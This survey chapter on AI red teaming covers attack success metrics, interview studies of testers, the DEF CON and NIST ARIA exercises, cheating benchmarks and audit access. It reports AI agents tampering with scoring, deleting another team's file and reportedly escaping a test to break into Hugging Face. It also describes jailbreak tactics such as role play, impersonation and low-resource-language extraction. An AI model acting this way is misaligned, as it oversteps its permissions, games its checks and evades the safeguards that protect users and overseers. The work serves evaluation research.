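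Teams often differ in how they count repeated attempts. Some send each prompt once, while others send it many times and count a success if any answer is harmful. Suppose 100 prompts have an average success rate of 10 per cent on a single attempt. If ten of them always work and the rest never do, trying each prompt ten times will still succeed with only ten. If every prompt works a tenth of the time, ten tries will succeed with about 65. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful prompts, varying how random the model's answers were. The average success rate for one attempt hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the rates for individual prompts changed a great deal. The average rate for single attempts can therefore be a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

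### Definitions that come with the data

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* is based on interviews with 22 people who had created or reused datasets for red teaming. The researchers looked for candidates in public collections of datasets and papers, and asked participants about their own published work. Fifteen participants were doctoral students. Only three came from industry, although the researchers had invited 16 people from industry. The interviews are therefore better evidence about public datasets than about how AI companies test their products.

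Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search. The possible prompts are practically endless, and the aim is to find as many as possible that work, preferably varied ones. The other two treated it as content classification. Researchers define a category such as hate speech in advance, then check whether the model's output belongs to it. Researchers who search also need a definition of harm, but they have less reason to examine it, because every success improves the score.

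Nineteen participants studied single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Only three studied longer conversations, including the two who treated red teaming as classification. Single exchanges are easier to test in bulk, but testing them alone misses harms that build up gradually. The researchers cite a test in which some models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five exchanges.

Ten participants had reused existing datasets and usually kept the datasets' definitions of harm. One used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories, and found that most of its more than 100 harmful actions were rewordings of others. Such repetition can distort the attack success rate. If 60 of 100 prompts are versions of one request, and the model answers only those, the rate is 60 per cent, but it falls to zero once the developer blocks that request.

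Participants who built or adapted datasets had to make their own judgements about what counted as harm. One included mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought such advice was more serious than fake news about celebrities. One team collected examples of social stigma from papers and from people they asked, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used dataset, because he disagreed with their labels. None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

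The researchers conclude that practitioners overlook the setting in which people use a model, the kind of conversation they have with it, and who is at risk. This criticism is a little unfair to the creators of general datasets, who can't know whether a model will help children with homework or answer questions about insurance. The more serious mistake is to treat a good score on a general dataset as evidence that a particular product is safe for its users.

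Some definitions of harm are also more contested than others. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) sorted 104 research papers by the risks they studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Nineteen dealt only with risks that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any setting, such as leaking private information or writing code with security holes, and 14 covered both. Feffer and colleagues think the contested risks receive too much attention.

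A harm can be common and serious even if people draw its boundaries differently, so the disagreement alone doesn't support that conclusion. The supposedly uncontested risks can also depend on the setting. For example, someone who teaches computer security may have a good reason to ask for code with a security flaw. It would be more practical for every team to publish the definition it used, with examples of borderline answers and how it classified them.

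### Judging the answers

Even with a clear definition, some answers are hard to classify. A model may refuse at first and then provide the harmful information, or it may give fictional bomb instructions that wouldn't work. One participant in the 22 interviews said that jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, "aren't always as harmful as they seem".

What counts as harm also depends on local law and the language of the prompt. One participant working abroad wasn't sure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in his home country. Another asked a model whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin his vision, with a sarcastic remark that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer was not to worry. An English-only dataset would miss the Chinese answer, which is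 arguably equally bad advice.

Many participants automated the judging because they had too many answers to read. One had organised a competition that produced more than two million conversations. Keyword searches are quick but often wrong. Language models can apply more detailed criteria, but one participant found that they sometimes gave the same prompt different scores. Most participants trusted human judgement more, yet only eight reported using people to check answers. Few described criteria for choosing those people, although someone's background may affect which answers they find offensive.

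A judge's mistakes matter more as models improve and attacks succeed less often. Suppose an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the judge wrongly counts 2 per cent of harmless answers as harmful. The measured success rate will be about 3 per cent, and two thirds of the recorded successes will be mistakes. If the attack succeeded half the time, the measured rate with the same judge would be 51 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. When recorded successes are rare, people can check every one. Finding the harmful answers that the judge missed is much harder, because they are scattered among thousands of harmless ones.

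### Red teaming inside organisations

University researchers can mostly choose their own targets, but employees and contractors often can't. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. The first two interviews were pilots, and the other 15 participants included six from technology companies, two from outside testing firms, two who worked on government projects and five university researchers. More than half the participants had less than a year's experience.

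A red teamer's typical day might include reading about new threats, planning tests, simulating attacks and writing up the results. Red teamers often proposed fixes too, which is traditionally the job of a separate "blue team" of defenders. Few used any research on the product's users. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of one company's shopping platform. The dataset creators had also rarely considered who was at risk. This shared finding is more convincing because the two studies recruited different kinds of people.

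Some participants worked from lists of words. One expert received four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor the internet, and checked whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A red teamer at a social media company worked in a group of four that divided up a keyword list and discussed only those words. A chatbot that avoided the listed words could pass such a test and still give a teenager dangerous advice.

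Eleven participants described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and may delay the product. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win. Another helped test a weather prediction system and found that his team could pause the sensors that supplied its data. He said leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, and that the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

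An engineer at an online shopping company described a different way of limiting the work. She thought regulators were unlikely to single out her company as long as it wasn't the worst, so it would "aim to be the second least" compliant. By contrast, a team testing a psychological therapy product arranged for counsellors to support any test users who showed signs of distress. The sample was small and grew partly through participants' own contacts, so it can't show which kind of practice is more common. Ren and colleagues also give only the testers' side of these disputes, and a manager might have had good reasons to stop an attack on a weather service.

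Most of the red teamers' companies offered no formal psychological help with disturbing material. One participant said that staff had to "take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Labelling violent or pornographic images and videos was especially hard on people.

Ren and colleagues argue that this work falls disproportionately on people with little power. Several of their examples involve junior staff. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The study has less evidence about women. One woman said that her managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained about its effects or left. She described one workplace and was one of only two women among the 17 participants, so the study can't establish how the industry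 divides this work between men and women.

### How far the comparison with content moderation holds

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) warn that AI companies may repeat the mistakes of social media companies. The essay, by four Microsoft researchers, compares red teaming with content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts. It covers values, labour and psychological harm, and reports no new research.

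The argument about values starts with who decides what counts as harm. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. AI companies also began by testing internally, using their own lists of harms. These lists closely resemble those of social media companies and include violence, hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and misinformation. The public has little chance to point out harms that staff overlook, because companies disclose so little about the tests.

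Gillespie and colleagues argue that many different people do red teaming, on very different terms. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal whose organisers included OpenAI and Microsoft staff, lists permanent employees, contracted experts, crowd workers, volunteers and ordinary users. An employee has a secure job but may be unable to refuse a task or speak publicly about it. A crowd worker hired online may have no colleagues to talk to and no prospect of promotion. Gillespie and colleagues expect companies to move more of the work to outside contractors, often abroad, as social media companies did, which would make it harder to find out who the workers are and to protect them.

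The psychological argument has the strongest precedent, which comes from content moderation. Repeated exposure to disturbing posts has left some moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, and several have sued their employers. Red teamers may see similar material, but they also have to produce it. Someone might spend the day pretending to be a racist or a sex trafficker to test how the model responds. Gillespie and colleagues think this can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. They recommend warnings, breaks, the right to decline a topic, and contact with others who do the same work. They also point out that workers who need a therapist may not visit one because they fear for their jobs or are ashamed to ask, so low use of therapy doesn't prove that workers don't need it.

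At the time, there was little direct research on how red teaming affects people. The interviews in China support some of these concerns, but they can't show how many red teamers suffer lasting harm. That would require measuring the health of a larger group over time and comparing it with that of people in similar jobs.

Companies can automate red teaming by having one language model write the prompts and another judge the answers, so that nobody has to read most of the output. Gillespie and colleagues argue that people will still do some of the work, and that companies may neglect them because the process looks automatic. One of the Chinese red teamers described this problem. He labelled harmful content so that developers could train automated tools that were supposed to spare people from seeing it.

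When an automated judge selects which answers people check, the remaining human work may also be more distressing per hour. If 2 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, someone who checks 1,000 at random will see about 20 harmful ones. If 90 per cent of the answers the judge selects are harmful, someone who checks 1,000 of those will see about 900. Red teams may need far fewer reviewers, but each will need more protection.

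The comparison with content moderation is weaker in two respects. First, a social media company has to decide about posts as fast as its users write them, whereas a red team can stop once it has a large enough sample. Second, much current testing concerns what AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, do rather than what they write. Checking whether an agent deleted the wrong file can be tedious, but it is unlikely to traumatise the person doing it. The comparison holds best for tests that produce violent, abusive or sexual material, particularly images and video.

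### What shared tests and automation make possible

Critics of automated testing sometimes underestimate the limits of human testers, who get tired and tend to return to whatever worked before. Feffer and colleagues found that crowd workers with limited time kept probing the same kinds of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there, so harder areas might go untested. An automated system can work through every category on a list, send the same prompts to dozens of models, and send them again after a developer changes something. Without that repetition, it is hard to tell whether a fix worked or the next tester asked different questions.

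Eleven of the Chinese participants had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, describing them as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The study appeared in November 2025, so their complaints may not apply to current tools.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, lets customers compare models on a common measure. It publishes results from 17 sets of tests. Two of them measure how often attacks get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, with results for 54 models. For chemical weapons, a single attempt has a 1.4 per cent chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's own researchers run the tests on each new model, so customers don't have to compare figures that each developer has calculated differently.

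Another set of tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, when nobody is attacking them. The cheating rate is calculated much like an attack success rate, as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

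The results below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
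| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Interviews with testers could not have produced this comparison. It also shows that a model's developer can be a poor predictor of how often it cheats, since one of Google DeepMind's two models in the table cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and the other in 62.8 per cent.

Small differences are harder to interpret than large ones. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4 per cent, and so does a model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. A customer can easily avoid the first model's cheating if they know which scenario triggers it. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario, but the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash requires differences in at least 15 of the 25.

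A deleted file is a minor harm, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that a model that cheats when little is at stake will cause more trouble when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA reports that, in research Anthropic published in August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test.

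A common measure still depends on how someone defines harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures cheating but defines it differently. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an agent cheats if it goes outside the permitted scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Deleting the other team's file would count only if the scope or the rules excluded it. A model could therefore have different cheating rates in the two sets of results without behaving differently. AISI finds cases with an automated monitor, which it checked against examples that people had identified. Because the monitor may miss some cheating, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

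Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, even by accident. That makes the scores more trustworthy, but outsiders can't check individual questions. The researcher who rejected 100 of HarmBench's copyright prompts could do so only because the prompts were public. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few independent experts inspect the private questions and report how many they would label differently.

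Automated testing also depends on people to find attacks. Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, in which people look for weaknesses that nobody has listed yet. In all six of the company and public exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. It makes sense for people to find new kinds of failure and for automated tests to measure how common each kind is and whether it comes back.

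### Testing the organisation as well as the model

Those six exercises took place between 2021 and 2023 and included tests of GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. They otherwise had little in common. Some teams looked for specific threats to national security, others for anything "harmful". Crowd workers and participants at a live event typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies mentioned testing that lasted six or seven months. Specific examples of harmful output were published for only three exercises, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

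They also found that none of the six exercises led a company to decide against releasing its model. This alone doesn't mean the tests were just for show, because a company can reasonably release a model after fixing the problems. But the companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the problems were gone.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testing a finished model starts too late and covers too little. They want red teams to challenge the whole organisation at seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI. During maintenance, it might check whether frequent false alarms have led staff to ignore alerts. Lawyers, managers and people who know the setting would take part alongside technical staff.

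The weather prediction system shows why this could help. A team that asked at the design stage what would happen if the sensors stopped sending data might have found the weakness while it was still easy to fix. Hazard analysts ask similar questions, and Majumdar and colleagues draw on the same theory of systems. Red teams also try to make the failure happen, and a failure they produce is harder to dismiss than one shown in a diagram.

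Majumdar and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they acknowledge several obstacles. Companies would have to change how their departments work together, methods from computer security may not suit models that behave unpredictably, and much of the necessary software doesn't exist. They say less about the problem the Chinese contractors faced, which is that a red team may have to criticise the people who pay it. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while an external team that would recommend it often has no power to enforce it. A wider investigation would make these problems worse, because it would expose managers' decisions as well as the model's faults.

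## Public red teaming and field tests: DEF CON 2023 and NIST's ARIA pilot

A company's own red team may hesitate to criticise it, and so may outside contractors, who want to keep it as a client. Public red teaming uses volunteers who have no such ties. The best-known exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. A year later, in its ARIA pilot, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, evaluated chatbots through public red teaming, scripted tests and ordinary use to compare the results.

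### The DEF CON exercise

Two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, ran the event with the AI Village, a group that organises AI activities at DEF CON. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sponsored it. The event included language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire).

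Each participant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, link every task to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Success was clear-cut in some tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number or get a sum wrong, but took judgement to assess in others, such as getting it to assert that people of a certain group are less "valuable" than others.

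Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that there were seven judges. If they shared the work equally, each graded about 900 submissions.

In two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, of which the judges accepted 2,702. That is 42 per cent of submissions, although the slides give 45.39 per cent. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) divided by all conversations and reported 15.5 per cent. The share of submissions measures how often judges agreed with participants who believed they had succeeded, while the share of conversations measures how often a conversation led to an accepted success. Neither estimates how often ordinary users meet a failure, because the participants were trying to cause one.

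The participants also spread their effort unevenly. Three tasks attracted 31 per cent of the conversations: the credit card, the faulty sum, and persuading an AI systems administrator to grant extra access. Another 5 per cent went to three tasks on false information about citizens' rights, failures in languages other than English and inconsistent treatment of minority groups. The top three scorers each won a $4,500 graphics card, so contestants had a reason to pick tasks they expected to succeed at.

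### What the organisers found and published

Participants found it easiest to make the models state falsehoods. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions for faulty maths, 61 per cent for invented geography and 45 per cent for false legal information.

The organisers published their full report in April 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its main findings. The most successful attacks looked much like normal use. Participants asked for a story or a role play, or spoke with authority about a subject until the model agreed with them, even when the participants were wrong. Michigan Public (2023) describes a participant who posed as a private investigator and got a model to give detailed instructions for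 secretly tracking someone, including with Apple AirTags.

The organisers concluded that users might unintentionally steer a model in the same way, because they often tell chatbots about themselves and their opinions. This is plausible, but the contest did not test it, because its participants were all deliberately trying to make the models fail.

The organisers made the conversations available for research and suggested that developers use them as a benchmark. However, the data don't show which company's model produced each answer, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a particular company fixed its model. The overall success rate also averages results from very different systems, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with additional safeguards.

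The AI Village changed the format the following year. *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that a developer can dismiss a single bad answer as a fluke, since no model is right every time. Participants therefore had to submit a set of examples showing that a flaw recurred. They tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people took part and filed 200 reports. A panel from OLMo's safety programme ruled on changes to the model's documentation and awarded cash for findings that justified telling the public more. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls this version "less flashy and more procedural". It also made it easier to learn what became of the findings, because each report needed a decision from the developer.

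### Prompting is only part of the work

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They argue that red teaming includes deciding when to test, whom to invite, what counts as a problem and how to use the results, as well as prompting the model. At DEF CON, the organisers and their partners had made most of these decisions before the event began.

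Singh and colleagues also ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". A company clearly benefits from thousands of free attacks on its model, but it is less obvious what the volunteers get in return. Supporters of public red teaming make three claims about this, each with different evidence.

Public red teaming finds different failures because participants try things that a developer's staff might never think to test. Carlos Moreno came to DEF CON from Oklahoma, which had recently passed a law on what schools may teach. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that he used his session to see how students there might use chatbots to navigate conflicts over the teaching of history.

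Singapore has produced stronger evidence. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes an exercise in which IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asia-Pacific countries, and over 300 people took part online. They looked for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) gives early results from a later exercise, comparing attempts to extract protected information in English and in Khmer, Cambodia's main language. Extracting the information took 58 techniques and more than an hour in English, while in Khmer the model disclosed it immediately when asked, "Do you know any special words?"

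This single comparison supports recruiting people who know a particular language or place, but not necessarily a crowd, since a company could have found the same weakness by hiring one Khmer speaker. None of these exercises had a public group and a company's own team test the same model for the same length of time. Doing so and counting the failures that only one side found would test the claim directly.

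**Public red teaming gives affected people influence.** Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) that public exercises run with a government can help civil society keep its power to set the agenda for AI. Three of them worked at Humane Intelligence, which organises such exercises. At DEF CON in 2023, however, participants chose from the organisers' agenda and tested models that companies had already built. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, Singh and colleagues think red teaming can achieve more while a system is still in development.

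The 2024 contest is better evidence of participants' influence, because they could get a developer to change its documentation. But this required assembling a convincing dataset, a skill most people affected by a model don't have. Kennedy and colleagues also report that Singapore's government is following up on its exercise's findings. None of these exercises gave participants a say in whether to use a system, the question Amsterdam's welfare recipients advised on.

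**It educates the public.** SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the community group Black Tech Street brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the Greenwood district of Tulsa. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, argued that the models' many problems can't be solved unless more people learn to test them.

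Singh and colleagues concluded that the events can teach people about the limits of AI tools. This is the most believable of the three claims, because anyone who has talked a chatbot into a false answer has seen that it can be wrong. But attendance figures don't measure how much people learned or whether they later relied on chatbots more sensibly. Organisers could find out cheaply by asking participants the same questions before the event and a few months afterwards.

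### Three ways to test the same chatbot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme began with a pilot in autumn 2024. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025) that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application performed at least one of three harmless tasks, which stood in for more serious ones.

| Task | What the application should do | What the task stands in for |
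|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Protecting private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Respect the user's diet and preferences | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | Stating falsehoods confidently |

The substitution makes it easy to involve the public, because nobody has to handle real secrets or read disturbing material. It also weakens construct validity. A developer may train a model intensively to protect medical records but not plot twists, so a poor score on spoilers might be weak evidence of how well the model protects medical records.

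The applications faced three levels of testing, which the pilot report from NIST (2025) sets out in detail.

- In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script. The meal planner's had eight prompts, which began with a request for 4 July hamburgers and hot dogs and went on to add a nut allergy, a budget and a guest with coeliac disease.
- In red teaming, members of the public tried to make the application break its rules, either by releasing what it should withhold or by withholding what it should release. Any adult living in the United States could join, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled.
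- In field testing, people used the application for needs of their own, such as planning a meal around their own diet.

Mark Przybocki of NIST argues in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects that are "not known ahead of time". Red teamers in the pilot could report such effects in a questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had produced anything harmful outside the assigned task.

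### How the score works

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST turned the evidence into a number, the Contextual Robustness Index. Annotators read the conversations and answered set questions about them, such as whether the application had broken a rule. Red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires about their experience. NIST then combined the answers into the index in five steps.

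1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher means riskier.
2. Combine the answers to each question.
3. Combine the questions, keeping annotators and testers apart.
4. Average the annotators' and testers' scores to get one score for each level of testing. Model testing has only the annotators' score.
5. Take the highest of the three levels as the application's overall score.

NIST mostly used the mean in the second and third steps, but sometimes used the median for field testing. The published scores cover three applications and draw on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated conversations.

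| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against ranking the applications, because each had a different task and the scores come without uncertainty estimates. Comparing one application's scores across the test levels is more informative. The travel planner and the TV guide appeared safer in scripted tests than in tests with people, while the meal planner appeared much riskier in the scripted tests.

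### Why the levels disagreed

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model handled scripted prompts badly, or the script didn't resemble real use. The published figures are evidence against the first. Annotators also read the field testers' conversations and scored them at 3.56, far below the 6.30 they gave the scripted ones. Because annotators gave both scores, the difference can't be explained by users missing problems.

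Chance could explain some of this, since the meal planner's high scores come from small samples, as Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Taking the highest level as the overall score is cautious, but it means the result can depend entirely on the level with the least evidence.

The TV guide's high field-testing score depends on NIST's use of the median for its testers' five questionnaire scores, which were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0. The median is 5.00, but the mean is 3.33, which would have reduced the field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the riskiest level, and the overall score would have been 3.55. A score of 5.00 is the middle of the scale, so these testers seem to have been lukewarm about the application rather than unhappy with it.

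The score of 0 came from a question about spoilers. Field testers strongly disagreed that the TV guide had revealed any, but annotators scored the same level of testing 3.26 for broken rules. Both could be right, since annotators also counted withholding harmless information as a violation. Or the testers may not have recognised the spoilers, which is likely with a series they hadn't seen. Interviewing testers after each session could have shown which explanation was correct.

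Annotators answered five questions at all three levels, including ones about broken rules and outdated information. Averaging only those five gives more consistent results.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Red teaming now produces a higher score than field testing for every application, as expected, since red teamers try to provoke failures. The two kinds of human testing therefore agree better than the headline scores suggest, and the script's results differ from both.

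Scores on some of the other questions barely differed between the applications. On irrelevant information in field testing, the three scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three different models are unlikely to include the same amount of irrelevant information when discussing travel, television and food, so these scores probably reflect the annotators or the scoring method more than the applications. Only two annotators worked on this category across the whole pilot, and they made 65 annotations.

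Even deciding whether an application had broken a rule was often difficult. In the pilot's initial annotations, annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. Violations would probably be harder to judge for a model that handles dangerous information rather than television plots.

### ARIA in 2026

NIST published the pilot report in November 2025. The programme's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only pilot documents in June 2026. NIST has since concentrated on helping others run their own tests. Its publications list includes a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026. NIST's draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until 6 October.

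Anyone who uses the manual will have to decide what the results are for. NIST did not design ARIA for certification or oversight, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*. A regulator that wanted to set a maximum score would first need to know how much the score changes when different people repeat the test.

### Whom the volunteers resemble

One objection to public exercises is that volunteers doing short tasks don't resemble the communities a system affects or the skilled attackers who might abuse it.

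The first half is largely right about DEF CON. The sponsored students and Tulsa residents made up at most about one in eight participants, and the rest were mostly people who attend a hacking conference. ARIA opened its red teaming to every adult in the country, but Kennedy and colleagues invited applications from professionals such as AI researchers, lawyers and software engineers. The field tests came closer, because people brought their own diets and travel plans. But with 19 testers, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would have only about one member present on average, and more than a third of the time it would have none.

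Time limits also make volunteers a poor substitute for determined attackers, so their failure to break a model in 50 minutes is weak evidence that nobody can. The English attack in Singapore took longer than a whole session at DEF CON. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. That rate is lower than DEF CON's, but the models and targets were different, and a patient attacker may need only one success.

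Public red-teaming events can still attract skilled people. At DEF CON, judges accepted 81 per cent of the three winners' submissions, about twice the overall rate. After the ARIA exercise, Humane Intelligence chose the red teamers for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers.

The objection also leaves out ordinary users, whom volunteers resemble fairly well. People can cause some failures without skill or bad intentions. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes someone who typed "good nurses" into an image generator to recreate a demonstration of gender bias and accidentally got sexual pictures. Fifty minutes is plenty of time to find a fault like that. The developer of a meal planner could ask a general crowd to look for everyday mistakes, recruit people with coeliac disease or severe allergies to judge the recipes, and pay specialists to spend weeks attacking the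 planner's safeguards.

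## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

The volunteers at DEF CON and in NIST's pilot could talk to a chatbot but saw almost nothing of the company behind it. An outside auditor can see more if the company agrees. Access matters most at frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, because they do much of their safety testing in private and choose what to publish.

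| What the auditor examines | A question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The model | Could it give working help with a biological weapon if someone removed its safeguards? |
| The product | Do the filters and instructions around the model stop such a request? |
| Internal documents | Did the company's own tests find problems that it didn't publish? |
| Staff | Did the testers have enough time before the launch? |
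| Decisions | When a test went badly, who decided to go ahead, and what did they know? |

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three levels of access from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company builds and uses its system.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it misses |
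|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | That the system gave a particular answer | Failures that nobody thought to provoke |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to a different answer | Most of the model's inner workings |
| White-box | Has full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can train it further | Whether the model has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show | The company's data, methods and reasons |
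| Outside-the-box | Sees training data, code, documentation, deployment details or internal test results | Where a fault came from, and whether the company's precautions make sense | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also test it |

Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 of an auditor's requests for help with a biological weapon. An auditor with black-box access can report only that it refused those requests. White-box access would let the auditor train the model to stop refusing and then ask again. If it now gives working instructions, public safety depends on the safeguards and on nobody stealing the weights. The auditor might also learn from the company's documents that it had trained the model on those same 1,000 requests, so the refusals would be very weak evidence that the model refuses other such requests.

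Auditors need documents as well as access to the model, because they can't assess the training data from the weights alone or run tests with only documents. Companies worry that auditors might leak the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any procedure on the model through an interface that prevents copying.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue for black-box testing as the minimum. If a system gives a harmful answer, nobody can dispute that the system produced it, whereas a worrying email or a strange pattern in the weights needs interpretation. Auditors can also repeat the same test on many systems with little effort and without seeing trade secrets. But Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how much more access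 auditors should normally get.

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that voluntary outside audits of the leading models had mostly used black-box access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted outside auditors, but still only black-box access for independent researchers and civil society groups.

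### The dispute over chatbots' voting answers

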